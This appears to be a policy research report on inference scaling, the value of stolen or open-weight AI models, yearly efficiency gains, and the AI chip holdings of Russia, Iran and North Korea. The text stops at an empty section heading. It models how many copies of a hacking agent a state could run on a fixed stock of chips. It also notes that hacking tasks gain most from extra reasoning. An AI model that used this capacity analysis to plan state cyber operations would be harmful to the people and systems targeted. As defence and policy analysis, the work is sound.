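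*When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026) proved that progress from repeated attempts must follow this pattern when measured in Elo, the rating system used in chess. A lead of 400 Elo points means ten-to-one odds of winning. Suppose one side makes n independent attempts at a task and the other makes m, using the same model. Each attempt is equally likely to be the best, so the odds that the best one belongs to the first side are n to m, which gives that side a lead of 400 × log₁₀(n ÷ m) points. Making ten times as many attempts therefore adds 400 points, whatever the task.

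Tests that count solved tasks need a different explanation. AISI suggests that each larger budget lets models solve another group of longer tasks. If about as many tasks need 1 to 10 million tokens as need 10 to 100 million, each tenfold increase in the budget will add about the same number of successes. The line cannot stay straight forever, since no model can score above 100 percent.

### How much recent progress came from longer outputs

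Reasoning models improved both because training made them better at each step and because they wrote more steps. Ord's *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* separates the two effects by comparing Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 with the older model he assumed it was built from. He plotted the newer model's scores against the length of its answers and estimated its score at the older model's answer length. He attributed the improvement over the older model at that length to training and the rest to the extra tokens.

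On a set of hard mathematics problems, training added 6 percentage points and longer reasoning added 28, so longer reasoning accounted for 82 percent of the gain. The share was 63 percent on a test of graduate-level science questions and 92 percent on a mock version of AIME. The reasoning was up to 30 times as long as before. Anson Ho and Arden Berg of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI trends, had earlier attributed about half of the gain to longer reasoning. They noted that even with its reasoning switched off, the newer model wrote about twice as much as the older one, which made their estimate uncertain. Ord used this difference in length in his calculation.

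Ord's analysis, published in October 2025, covers one pair of models from one company and depends on his guess about which model came first. It also divides the gain between the new training and the extra tokens, although the older model could not have made good use of 30 times as many tokens without that training.

### Ord's argument about copies and stolen weights

Ord began from reports in late 2024 that making models much larger than GPT-4 was bringing only modest gains. He argued that the economics of AI would change if developers scaled up inference instead. A company that has trained a leading model can use the same chips to run it, and Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had estimated that those chips could run millions of copies at once. If each task needed 100 times more inference compute, that number would fall to tens of thousands.

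The same reasoning led Ord to conclude that stolen weights would lose value. Theft saves the cost of training, which was falling about fourfold per year for a given level of ability. The thief still has to pay for inference, which would be most of the total cost for anyone who wants to use the model as widely as its developer does. Open weights would become less useful, and less dangerous, for the same reason.

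Ord softened these conclusions in October 2025, when he wrote that inference scaling would only "somewhat" reduce the value of weights. He made an exception for thieves who want excellent results on a few tasks, such as working out how to make a chemical or biological weapon. Inference scaling helps them because they can use a lot of compute on each task and reach the necessary level with a weaker model. He cited research by Pablo Villalobos and David Atkinson of Epoch AI, which suggests that a tenfold increase in inference compute can improve results as much as a three- to tenfold increase in training compute. He also expected export controls on chips to work less well, since inference can run in many small data centres instead of one large one. Being able to use small data centres would help a state that gets its chips in small batches.

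Ord's own cost formula gives an idea of how far the exception reaches. He approximated the compute used over a model's life as N × D for training plus N × T for use, where N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and T the number of tokens processed in use. The share of that total that a thief avoids paying is therefore:

share saved by theft = D ÷ (D + T)

Ord's rough figure for D is 10 trillion tokens. A thief who ran a thousand tasks of 100 million tokens each would use 100 billion tokens and save 99 percent of the total. At 10 million such tasks, the saving would fall to 1 percent. The formula leaves out that training takes about three times as much arithmetic per token as inference, and including this would make the saving larger.

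A state could therefore run thousands of long agent jobs before inference cost it as much as training would have. This comparison probably understates the value of the weights to Iran or North Korea, which could not afford to train such a model. However, a state that saves 99 percent may still lack the chips for the remaining 1 percent.

Some recent results show how much a small number of expensive runs can achieve. Willison (2026) reported that in July 2026 Anthropic announced weaknesses that its Claude model had found in cryptographic methods, using about $100,000 worth of tokens. Soon afterwards OpenAI published ten results on mathematical problems that had seen no progress for at least a decade. Willison took the token cost to be under $2,000 per problem, but the announcement, as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, could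 also mean $2,000 for all ten. Willison noted that OpenAI did not say how many other problems it had tried without success. Both companies used unreleased models, which a state would have to steal.

### Kidd's version of the argument

In *Implications of the inference scaling paradigm for AI safety* (January 2025), Ryan Kidd expected inference scaling to make leading models smaller than they would otherwise have been, because developers could use longer reasoning instead of more parameters. Smaller files are easier to steal and harder to stop by limiting how much data can leave a data centre. But a stolen model would be very expensive to run. OpenAI's o3 had just set a record on a set of visual puzzles at about $3,000 per puzzle. Kidd concluded that terrorist groups would struggle to make much use of a stolen model, and that if a government stole one, the country with the most chips and electricity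 might still have the advantage.

The largest open-weight models have grown. Kimi K3 has nearly three times as many parameters as Moonshot's K2 models. A state that wants to use K3 as an agent needs both enough memory for a huge model and enough chip time for long tasks. Kidd treated these requirements as alternatives, so his conclusion about chips and electricity has stronger support for these models than his own argument gave it.

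### Fewer copies, larger jobs

Ord's figure of one hundredth as many copies can mislead if each copy now does a much bigger job. An agent that uses a billion tokens to do a week's work is not wasting compute just because a chatbot can answer a question with a thousand tokens. A state loses out when token use grows faster than the amount of work it replaces.

Ord tried to measure this in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* with data from METR, a research group that times skilled people on software tasks and then gives the same tasks to AI agents. He divided the cost of running a model by the number of hours a person needs for tasks that the model could complete half of the time. GPT-5 cost about $13 per human hour on 45-minute tasks and about $120 per human hour on two-hour tasks, which is roughly what a human engineer costs. Ord warned that the figures for OpenAI's models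 relied on estimated prices and could be several times too high.

The steep rise came near the limit of what GPT-5 could do. In a comment on *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"*, a post that separated these two causes of higher spending, Ord agreed that models do much better at lower budgets. At those budgets, the length of task that some models can handle grows much faster than the compute they use, before the gains shrink. A state short of chips would therefore get the most from its chips by giving its agents tasks well within their ability.

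### Which tasks reward more inference

Ord expected inference scaling to help most with problems that take people a long time and have answers a machine can check. McFadyen and colleagues tested up to 12 models and found broadly this pattern. On FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, going from 1 million to 10 million tokens per problem raised the average score by about 12 percentage points. However, this test used only 12 problems, and the gain varied widely between models. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam rose by a similar amount between 64,000 and 5 million tokens. On tests of hacking skill, nearly all the models were still improving at the largest token budgets.

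Raising the limit from 16,000 to 10 million tokens added only 0.3 points on HealthBench, which scores answers to medical questions. AISI attributes the difference to whether an agent can check its own work. An agent attacking a computer can find out within seconds whether its method worked, but one writing political messages has no comparable way to tell which draft will change a reader's mind. Extra reasoning will therefore probably help hacking more than propaganda, although none of these tests measured propaganda directly.

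### Where the gains flatten

Even on suitable tasks, a single agent eventually stops using its tokens well. Liu and colleagues gave four commercial coding agents up to 100 million tokens on each of 14 problems with no known best answer, such as packing shapes tightly or making code run faster. At first the agents improved faster than independent attempts would have, because they learned from their earlier tries. By the largest budgets, all four were improving more slowly than independent attempts would have. On one packing problem, three separate sessions sharing 100 million tokens beat a single long session by 264 Elo points, equivalent to winning about 82 percent of comparisons, and beat ten short sessions by 355 points.

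Bai and colleagues found a similar limit on ordinary software repairs. When the same model tried the same problem four times, the runs that used more compute were no more accurate than those that used a moderate amount, and in the high-compute runs the model often reopened and re-edited the same files. A run may use more compute because the model is stuck, so this result does not prove that a bigger compute budget is useless. But it suggests that an operator can save a lot of compute by stopping long runs early.

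A weak model also cannot make up for its weakness by running longer. In AISI's tests, newer models gained more from extra tokens than older ones did, and some older models stopped improving well before they reached the token limit. This counts against the idea that model weights matter less as inference compute matters more. A state with few chips has even more reason to want a better model, since it will get more from each token.

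### Moving the cost back into training

The most important reply to Ord and Kidd is that developers can do much of the reasoning once, during training. In a process called distillation, they run a compute-intensive model on many problems, keep the solutions that work and train another model on them. The new model, which may also be smaller, learns to reach similar answers with less reasoning. The writer Gwern made this point in a comment on Kidd's post, arguing that a model like o1 was most valuable as a source of training data for its successors.

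Ord had also considered this possibility, and described how DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero repeated the process many times. The program searched through thousands of possible moves to play better than its network could alone, then trained the network to predict the results of that search. After 40 days, the network without any search had a rating of 3,055, about the level of a professional player. With search, it reached 5,185, so search still added more than 2,000 points even after training had moved much skill into the weights.

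Language models have since shown similar savings. Epoch AI compared two OpenAI models that each solved about 27 percent of FrontierMath. In April 2025, o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens, while in December GPT-5.2 used about 5 million. Distillation may be one reason, but developers also train models to reason more concisely, and GPT-5.2 may be a stronger model.

A state that downloads or steals such a model also gets its savings in inference compute. It can also distil its own model using answers from a more capable one. Caparelli Piochi notes in *The Inference Gap* that the resulting model can inherit abilities without the extra inference that first produced them. This reverses part of Ord's argument, because the more reasoning a developer builds into the weights, the more useful they are to a state that steals them and has few chips.

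Distillation works better for some jobs than others. Epoch AI warns that heavily distilled models seem more brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks, and that a model below some size may be unable to act as a capable general agent. Training also cannot remove the steps that a task requires. An agent breaking into a network still has to run each command and read the result, even if it needs to think very little in between.

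## How fast the compute for a fixed task is falling

The compute needed to reach a given level of performance falls every year, but the compute used by the best available models can rise. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) found in *The Price of Progress* that the price of reaching a fixed score on several AI tests fell five- to tenfold per year, while the price of running the leading model on those tests rose three- to eighteenfold. Both can happen at once because small gains at the top take much more computation. In their example, prices fall tenfold but a slightly better score requires 100 times as much inference, so the new record costs ten times as much as the old one.

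A state that keeps doing the same task needs less compute for it over time. But if its targets keep improving their defences, it may need better models that take more compute to run.

### Estimates at constant performance

Gundlach and colleagues collected the lowest price at which any company offered each model between April 2024 and November 2025, and multiplied it by the number of tokens the model used on each test. They estimated how fast the cost of a given score fell, leaving out any model that an earlier one had beaten on both score and price. The cost fell 5.3-fold per year on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and 11.7-fold on a mock version of AIME. On SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing bugs in public software, the estimate was 4.7-fold, but it comes from 13 data points and is compatible with no fall.

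The rate also depends on how hard the task is. On GPQA-Diamond, costs fell 31-fold per year for the highest range of scores and only 1.7-fold for the lowest. A state can probably expect large savings on tasks that models have only recently become able to do, and much smaller savings on simple tasks that cheap models already did well.

Epoch AI also puts the fall at very roughly five- to tenfold per year. In its FrontierMath comparison, GPT-5.2 used far fewer tokens than o4-mini but at a higher price per token, so the cost fell about threefold in eight months, or fivefold per year. Earlier Epoch AI work suggested a fall of 10 to 1,000 times per year. Epoch AI now considers that work weak evidence because it did not account for reasoning models, which can have a low price per token and still cost more per task.

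The most useful estimate for a state with its own chips excludes hardware improvements. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) pools published figures and estimates that the work a model does per unit of compute grows 3.22-fold per year, with a 90 percent interval of 1.54 to 6.75. The published figures differ by a factor of ten.

### Price and compute

Most of this evidence consists of prices, which can change for reasons unrelated to compute:

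price per task = tokens per task × compute per token × cost of compute × seller's markup

A state that runs models on chips it already owns gains only from the first two terms. Gundlach and colleagues tried to isolate these terms using open-weight models, which any company can host, so competition should keep the markup small. For these models, the cost of reaching a given score fell about 4.6-fold per year on both GPQA-Diamond and AIME. After they removed the fall in hardware prices, the gain was about threefold per year, close to Tadepalli's figure. The gain was much smaller when they included every open-weight model, not just the most economical, so a state has to choose its models well to get it.

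Prices per token can overstate or understate how fast the compute for a task is falling. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, found that these prices fell about 600-fold between 2020 and 2026, halving every 1.1 years for economy models and every 1.55 years for mid-tier ones. Those figures leave out changes in the number of tokens per task. Tunguz (2026), in *The Unsustainable Subsidy*, found that the prices of flagship models fell and then rose again, and suspected that OpenAI had sold its flagship below cost for a while. When a subsidy ends, customers pay more even if the model takes no more computation than before. This affects states that rent hosted models, but not those that run models on their own machines.

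### Smaller models and lower precision

Gundlach and colleagues do not break the threefold gain down further, but DeepSeek's recent models give an idea of where it comes from. DeepSeek released V3.2 in December 2025 and the first version of V4 in April 2026. The small V4-Flash beat V3.2 on most tests with fewer active parameters, even before either model had received its final training in reasoning and tool use.

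In September, less than five months after V4-Pro came out, the company released a larger Flash model. Its technical report, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), describes a base model about as good as V4-Pro's at knowledge, reasoning and coding. V4.1-Flash uses 16 billion active parameters to generate a token and 8 billion to read one, compared with 49 billion for V4-Pro. At two operations per active parameter, generating a token takes about a third of the arithmetic V4-Pro needs, and reading one takes about a sixth. The saving on reading is especially useful to a state with weak chips, which perform worst in prefill, the stage that processes input. The trend also supports Puri's argument that small models are enough for many harmful campaigns.

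V4.1-Flash still trails much larger models on agent tasks that require expert scientific knowledge. V4-Flash could match V4-Pro on reasoning tests only by using more tokens, which offsets part of the compute saved by using a smaller model.

Lower precision saves memory more than arithmetic. DeepSeek stores the experts in V4 at half a byte per parameter, which halves the memory they take up and the time needed to read them, compared with one byte. But *DeepSeek-V4* reports that current chips do this arithmetic no faster than with one-byte numbers, and estimates that future hardware could be a third more efficient. Going from two bytes to half a byte cut the memory to a quarter but left only four bits per parameter, so developers cannot reduce precision much further.

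### DeepSeek-V4 at a million tokens

Better attention methods bring the largest savings on long texts. A standard model compares each new token with every earlier one. V4-Pro avoids most of that work with two kinds of layer, which SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro inference benchmarks* describes. One kind merges the cache entries of every four tokens into one and uses only the 1,024 merged entries that look most relevant. The other merges the entries of every 128 tokens into one and uses all the merged entries, about 8,000 for a million-token text. Both also keep the most recent 128 tokens in full to preserve recent detail.

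With a million tokens of context, V4-Pro uses 27 percent as much computation per new token as V3.2 and 10 percent as much KV cache, even though it has more active parameters. V4-Flash uses 10 percent of V3.2's computation and 7 percent of its cache. If computation is the limit, a state could generate about 3.7 times as many tokens on the same chips by moving from V3.2 to V4-Pro. If memory is the limit, it could fit ten times as many requests in the same cache memory.

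These savings shrink as the text gets shorter. With a brief prompt, attention is a small part of the compute, and V4-Pro's additional active parameters probably make each token take more compute than it did with V3.2. An agent that has worked on a network for days would therefore benefit far more than a program that writes short posts.

V4.1-Flash stores 890 bytes of cache per token, about a quarter of what V4-Flash needs, so the cache for a million-token text takes up less than a gigabyte. Lengthening the text from 4,000 tokens to a million raises the computation for each new token by only a quarter.

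### Serving software, shorter answers and better chips

Better serving software can bring large gains within weeks, as with the hundredfold improvement on AMD's chips. Shan and colleagues also saw DeepSeek-V4-Pro's throughput on Nvidia's B300 triple in less than a week, largely because engineers grouped the experts' calculations instead of running them one at a time. Most of these gains make up for poor initial performance, so they are a bad guide to how much the same model will gain in its second year. Engineers have to repeat this work for each model with a new design.

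Developers also train models to use fewer tokens. DeepSeek says its October update to V4.1-Flash made the model score higher, work faster and produce shorter outputs (Deccan Chronicle, *DeepSeek Pushes Out Updated AI Model It Says is Faster, Leaner*, 2026). The American company Fireworks has retrained Kimi K3 to use fewer tokens.

Chips improve more slowly than models. Epoch AI calculates that the average performance per dollar spent on AI chips has risen about 49 percent a year since 2023. A state that cannot buy new chips does not get this improvement, but its opponents do.

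### Successive open-weight models

The largest open-weight models have become more demanding even as the compute for a given result has fallen. The table uses figures for 2026 releases from Raschka's *LLM Architecture Gallery*. The cache sizes are based on two bytes per stored number, though some developers, including DeepSeek, use fewer.

| Model | Weights released | Total parameters | Active parameters | KV cache per token |
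|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | April | 1 trillion | 32 billion | 69 KB |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | April | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 9.6 KB |
| Kimi K3 | July | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 27 KB |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | September | 552 billion, plus 196 billion in lookup tables | 16 billion (8 billion in prefill) | 3.1 KB |
| Mistral Large 4 | October | 1 trillion | 52 billion | 81 KB |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | November | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 33 KB |
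| Tencent Hy4 | November | 770 billion | 49 billion | 93 KB |

Codersera (2026) dates Kimi K2.6 to 20 April, and Moonshot published K3's weights on 27 July. In just over three months, the company's best open model went from 32 billion active parameters to 104 billion, raising the arithmetic per token 3.25-fold. At half a byte per parameter, the weights grew from about 0.5 to 1.4 terabytes. A state that replaced K2.6 with K3 would get roughly a third as many tokens from its chips if arithmetic were the limit. The loss could be smaller on long texts, because K3's cache uses less than half as much memory per token as K2.6's.

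That jump is a poor basis for a yearly growth rate, because K2.5, K2.6 and K2.7-Code all had the same design, and K3.1 Pro has as many active parameters as K3. Alibaba has since also released a model of this size, Qwen3.8-Max, with 2.4 trillion parameters, 95 billion of them active. NVIDIA describes it as needing data-centre-scale hardware.

Moonshot says K3's design yields 2.5 times more intelligence per unit of compute, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026). Intelligence has no standard unit, so this figure is hard to convert into the number of chips a given job needs.

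A state may not need the largest model for long. Six weeks after K3's weights came out, DeepSeek released V4.1-Flash, which performs about as well as K3 on mathematics and competitive programming with less than a sixth of the active parameters. A state that waited those six weeks could have saved most of the computation on such tasks, though it would still have needed K3 for the hardest work open models can do.

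### A fixed stock of chips

Suppose a state has enough chips to run 100 copies of an agent on some task and cannot get any more. The number it can run in later years is:

copies after t years = copies today × (e ÷ d)^t

Here e is the factor by which efficiency improves each year, and d is the factor by which the task's compute needs would grow each year if efficiency stayed constant. For a fixed task, d is 1. With e at Tadepalli's central estimate of 3.22, the state can run 322 copies after one year and more than 3,000 after three on the same chips.

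If defenders repair the flaws that the current model can find, the state needs a better model, and d rises above 1. Ten more percentage points on AIME took about 2.15 times as much compute, by Ord's reading of the o1 chart. If keeping up with the defence took a similar increase in compute every year, efficiency would still grow faster than the compute needed, and the state would have 336 copies after three years. If d reached 3.22, the number would stay at 100.

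The hardest case is a state that must always use the leading model. Gundlach and colleagues' figures for leading models already include efficiency gains, so they directly measure how fast the cost per copy rises.

| Situation | Compute per copy each year | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same task, slow efficiency gains | divided by 1.54 | 154 | 237 | 365 |
| Same task, central estimate | divided by 3.22 | 322 | 1,037 | 3,339 |
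| Same task, fast efficiency gains | divided by 6.75 | 675 | 4,556 | 30,755 |
| Defences raise the need 2.15-fold per year | divided by 1.5 | 150 | 224 | 336 |
| Defences raise the need 3.22-fold per year | unchanged | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Leading model needed, low estimate | multiplied by 3 | 33 | 11 | 4 |
| Leading model needed, high estimate | multiplied by 18 | 6 | less than 1 | less than 1 |

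The last two rows use the rise in price as an estimate of the rise in compute. Since chips became cheaper over the same period, compute per copy may have risen faster than price. The high estimate comes from a short period when reasoning models were new, and such growth is unlikely to last for three years. But even under the low estimate, the state could run only a handful of copies, compared with thousands if the task had stayed the same.

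Few operations would fit one row exactly, because some targets install every update while others run the same software for years. A state could run a few copies of its newest model against the first group and many copies of a model that needs less compute against the second. It would lose the ability to attack well-defended targets in bulk long before it lost the ability to attack neglected ones.

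Efficiency gains also don't improve the state's position relative to an opponent that uses them too. If both begin with 100 copies, and the opponent doubles its stock of chips each year while the state's stays fixed, the opponent has eight times as many copies as the state after three years, whatever the value of e. This gap matters most if the opponent uses its copies to find and repair flaws before the state can exploit them, and less for tasks that no one is defending against.

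Most of the efficiency gains require new weights, because smaller models, better attention and shorter answers mostly arrive as new models. A state that kept its old weights would gain only from better serving software and any compression it did itself, so its progress would probably be closer to the slow estimate. The supply of new open-weight models has been good so far. Gundlach and colleagues found that in November 2025 open-weight models were the cheapest way to reach low and middling scores on GPQA-Diamond, although closed models held the top scores. Mozilla estimates that the length of task open models can handle doubles every 3.9 months, compared with every 5.5 months for closed models.

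The supply of open-weight models could shrink. In December 2026 DeepSeek published a risk framework that restricts when it will release the weights of its most capable models (TechNode, *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights*, 2026). If DeepSeek withheld a model, a state that relied on its releases might have to steal that model, turn to another developer or keep using the last model it had downloaded.

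## Accelerators and electricity in Russia, Iran and North Korea

More efficient models let a state run more inference on the accelerators it already has. Russia probably has between 10,000 and 50,000 suitable chips on its own soil and Iran a few thousand at most, while North Korea's holdings are much harder to judge. All these estimates are rough because outsiders piece them together from company specifications, trade records, budgets and advertisements.

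### Russian clusters and smuggled servers

Russia's main AI developers are Sberbank (Sber), the state-owned bank behind the GigaChat model, and Yandex, the country's largest search company. Both bought Nvidia chips in bulk before Western governments tightened sanctions over the 2022 invasion of Ukraine. According to specifications published at the time, the three supercomputers Yandex unveiled in 2021 had about 3,800 A100s, the generation before the H100. Sber's two machines had about 1,200 older V100s and more than 700 A100s.

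Those counts leave out anything the companies have added since. Tom's Hardware's *Russia's Sberbank wants Chinese chips for its GigaChat AI* describes Sber's current hardware as a mixture of stockpiled Western GPUs, Chinese alternatives and Russian products, but gives no numbers. The chips of Nebius, a large AI cloud company, are easily miscounted as Russian because Yandex's founder set it up. The company operates from the Netherlands and sells computing power to Microsoft, as Kiselev (2026) notes in *Russia Is Not Even a Contender in the Global AI Race*.

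The largest documented addition came through smuggling. In October 2024 Bloomberg reported that, according to trade records, the Indian pharmaceutical company Shreya Life Sciences had sent 1,111 Dell AI servers worth about $300 million to Russia between April and August. That model holds eight Nvidia or AMD accelerators, so the shipments would have contained nearly 8,900, more than the Yandex and Sber machines of 2021 combined. The declared value is about $34,000 per accelerator, including its share of the server.

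Russian manufacturers also build machines around smuggled chips. In December 2025 Delta Computers unveiled the Delta Sprut XL, which it marketed as the country's most powerful AI platform. Sokolov's *Kremlin Adapting Western Chips for Military AI* found from the datasheet that it takes up to 20 Nvidia H200s. A full machine would have 2.8 terabytes of accelerator memory, enough to hold Kimi K3. Delta's founder, Andrey Chernyshev, has admitted that "unfortunately, for now, we are on foreign chips", and presents the server's dense layout as the company's own contribution. The datasheet is evidence that Delta expects to obtain some H200s, but it doesn't show how many machines Delta has sold.

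The 2021 machines and the Indian shipments add up to about 14,600 accelerators. Some of the older ones will have failed by now, but Bloomberg's records cover only five months of trade through one company. Two years of shipments at that rate would have brought in about 43,000 accelerators. The publicity probably damaged that route, though others may have replaced it. A range of 10,000 to 50,000 seems reasonable, with much better evidence for the lower end.

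The heavy use of Chinese models on Russian clouds is not evidence of a larger stock of accelerators. MTS customers used an average of about 26,000 tokens per second in the first half of 2026. At the rates LMSYS measured for DeepSeek-V4-Pro on H20s, about 25 chips could process that many input tokens, and a little over 50 could generate that many output tokens. MTS needs spare capacity for busy hours and may have less efficient software than LMSYS, but a few hundred accelerators should be plenty.

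### Chinese chips and Russian factories

During President Putin's visit to Beijing in May 2026, Sber's chief executive, German Gref, told Russian television that he hoped to run GigaChat on Chinese chips. He did not say which ones (Bryanski, 2026, *Sberbank seeks Chinese chips to power Russia’s GigaChat AI model*). Tom's Hardware considers Huawei's Ascend 950 family the most likely choice, and places the 950PR, the version for prefill, between Nvidia's H100 and H200 in inference performance.

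Sber would have to compete with ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba for Huawei's 950PR chips, and Chinese companies want more than Huawei can supply. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, committed $5.6 billion to 950PRs in early 2026. Huawei aims to make 750,000 that year, but its manufacturer, SMIC, has to discard many faulty chips and takes an estimated eight months to finish a processor.

However, Russia's needs are small by Huawei's standards. One percent of the 2026 target would be 7,500 chips, about half as many as all the accelerators documented in Russia, and ByteDance would hardly notice the loss. Sber's place in the queue therefore depends as much on politics as on production, and Putin and Xi Jinping signed a declaration during the visit that called for closer cooperation on AI. The Chinese government could probably get Sber several thousand chips if it wanted to. Sber would also need software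 for them, and if Huawei supplied only the 950PR, Sber would get a chip designed more for processing input text than for generating new text.

Russia is far from making its own AI accelerators. Sokolov cites a national plan to master 28-nanometre production by 2030, using technology that dates from 2011, while Tom's Hardware gives the target as 65 nanometres. Smaller figures mean finer, more efficient circuits, and the leading AI chips are at about 3 nanometres. In January 2026 Sber paid 27 billion rubles ($356 million) for 41.9 percent of Element, which accounts for about half of Russia's microelectronics output. Element makes chips for weapons and industry but no data-centre accelerators.

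At the price in the Indian shipments, the same $356 million would have paid for more than 10,000 accelerators. Sber therefore seems to have more trouble finding a seller than finding the money. But borrowing is expensive in Russia, and The Moscow Times' *Russia's Big Tech Firms Ramp Up Borrowing* reports that the debt of the country's largest technology companies rose 53 percent in 2025, to 2 trillion rubles.

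The central bank, which published the figure, did not say what caused the rise, so it may not reflect a rush to buy AI hardware. The online marketplace Wildberries had 802 billion rubles of short-term loans at the end of the year, nearly eight times as much as a year before. That increase of about 700 billion rubles is roughly as much as the debt of the whole group grew. The central bank does not name the companies in its total, but if Wildberries is one of them, online shopping may explain most of the borrowing.

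### Iran's purchases

Iran started with much less computing power. In 2021 it unveiled the Simorgh supercomputer, which Amirkabir University of Technology in Tehran had designed at a cost of about $4.5 million, partly with imported hardware. HPCwire's *Iran Launches Simorgh Supercomputer* (2021) gives its speed as 1 petaflops, or a quadrillion calculations per second. Supercomputer builders usually quote speeds for high-precision arithmetic, at which about 15 H100s could match Simorgh.

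Iran's government began buying GPUs in earnest around 2024. Hossein Afshin, the vice president for science and technology, said his office had spent a significant part of its resources on them in the Iranian year ending in March 2025. *VP* (2025), a notice from the Iranian government science body CISTC, reports that 12 universities and nearly 20 companies were by then connected to a shared AI platform.

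Afshin also promised a national "GPU farm", a data centre full of accelerators for Iranian developers. Iran Daily's *Iran to launch national GPU farm for AI training by late September* quoted him as saying that the equipment had already been bought. ANA's *VP* (2025), an Iranian news agency report from that August, gave early October as the opening date. In another ANA report, *VP*, one of Afshin's assistants described a plan for three such centres, including one in Tehran and one on Kish Island in the Persian Gulf. These announcements don't include the number of chips.

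Budgets are a better guide to the size of the stock, although the published figures conflict. *Iran's AI Ambitions* (2025), by Recorded Future, an American company that tracks state hackers, lists reported AI budgets of $50 million, $83 million and about $100 million. In January 2025 a national development fund added $15.6 million for universities and research centres, and $100 million in loans. This is probably the $115 million that The National's *Smart drones and smuggled chips* describes as earmarked for AI. Iranian officials had earlier spoken of $20 billion.

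The National also reports that Iranian buyers have paid three times the world price for GPUs. If the world price is the $34,000 from the Indian shipments, an accelerator costs Iran about $100,000, and the whole $115 million would buy about 1,100. Two other assumptions give an idea of the range:

- At the ordinary world price, the same $115 million would buy about 3,400 accelerators.
- If Iran had only the $50 million budget, spent half of it on chips and paid triple, it would get about 250.

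Mohammed Soliman, a technology analyst at the Middle East Institute, told The National that Iran can smuggle "small batches of legacy chips". Older chips are cheaper, so Iran could have more of them than these estimates suggest, but each would be less powerful. The budgets are also civilian, and the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), the military force that runs much of Iran's missile and cyber activity, may have bought chips with its own money.

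### The strike on Sharif University

Much of the Iranian state's AI work was concentrated in one building. In March 2025, Iran unveiled a prototype of its national AI platform, which nearly 100 researchers built with Sharif University of Technology in Tehran. Iran International's *Iran unveils national AI platform prototype* (2025) reports that the platform runs language models and agents on its own GPUs and is designed to keep working if the country loses its connection to the global internet. Iranian officials had already announced in late 2024 that they had moved all domestic AI projects onto this central infrastructure, according to Shafaqna's *Sharif University damaged in US-Israeli attacks on Iran*. The EU, Britain and Japan have sanctioned Sharif University for its part in military and missile projects.

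A US-Israeli airstrike hit the computing centre of Sharif University of Technology early on 6 April 2026, during the war that began on 28 February. In an open letter, the university's president wrote that the strike had destroyed servers and decades of research data (Sharif University of Technology, 2026). Financial Times' *How Iran’s military harnesses ChatGPT* reported severe damage to the data centre behind the national platform and to AI research laboratories. A professor told the Associated Press that all the university's web services were down (Arab Times, *Airstrike Hits Tehran’s Sharif University, Disrupts Online Systems*, 2026). None of these accounts gives the number of accelerators in the building.

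It is not certain that the attackers chose the building for its chips. The university's president believed they wanted to keep Iran from developing AI, but the United States and Israel gave no official reason, according to Al Jazeera's *Top university says US-Israel attack targeted Iran’s progress, AI learning*. The New Arab's *Iran top university struck as US-Israeli war cripples healthcare system* (2026) reported that Israel had said it would attack alleged military infrastructure inside Iranian universities. A former Sharif professor, whom Iranian media accused of leaking the centre's coordinates, pointed out that it was marked on Google Maps.

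Iran had good reasons to put its accelerators together. A single site needs only one cooling system and one team of engineers, and a large cluster gets more work out of each chip. But a single raid can destroy years of purchases, which Iran has to replace at three times the world price.

Inference can be split across small sites more easily than training can. A server with eight H200s has enough memory for DeepSeek-V4-Pro, so Iran could spread 1,000 such accelerators over 125 buildings. Each server would get through less work, and every site would need power, cooling and someone to fix it. An intelligence service with many separate jobs could accept those drawbacks. Iran's weapons makers have taken similar precautions. According to CSIS's *Preventing Iran's Military Reconstitution*, leaked documents from an Iranian defence company allege that every drone plant has two replacement sites. Iran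 has too few accelerators to keep duplicate servers in the same way.

It may have done so already. The Financial Times reported that Iran has built much of its AI infrastructure on open-source and local models, hosted on closed networks that outsiders can hardly observe. The strike did not stop small operations. Recorded Future's *AI Has Enhanced Iran’s Asymmetric Playbook During the 2026 Conflict* (2026) describes an attack on an American vehicle-tracking company five days after it. A group probably tied to Iranian intelligence reportedly used ChatGPT, a hosted model, to improve the script that deleted the company's databases.

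Iran has attacked data centres too. In early March its drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Bahrain. Soliman (2026) calls the strikes deliberate and targeted in *The Impact of the Iran War on the Gulf’s Grand AI Plans*. In October the head of Iran's Supreme National Security Council threatened to attack cables, data centres and AI facilities in the region if the war escalated again, according to Fortune's *Senior Iranian official threatens to attack cables, data centers, and AI facilities* (2026). Any state that concentrates its chips at one known site now risks losing them early in a war.

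### North Korea's money

North Korea is poor, but its hackers have plenty of money. In November 2026 the news site The Record reported that the FBI had blamed North Korea for the theft of about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in late October. That is more than ByteDance committed to Huawei's 950PRs. At the triple price Iranian buyers pay, it would buy about 62,000 accelerators. North Korea will lose part of the money to laundering and has other uses for the rest, but even a tenth would buy about 6,000.

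Money is therefore a poor guide to North Korea's stock of accelerators, and access to chips probably limits it more. Someone has to sell the country servers and get them in, but it has few trading partners, and its neighbours and the United States watch its cargo closely. The obvious route is across its long border with China.

North Korea has people who could use AI accelerators. A January 2024 study by Hyuk Kim for the website 38 North described North Korean work on machine learning for wargaming, surveillance and nuclear reactor safety. Such research can run on a few ordinary graphics cards, so it is not evidence of a large cluster.

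### How smuggled chips arrive and how long they last

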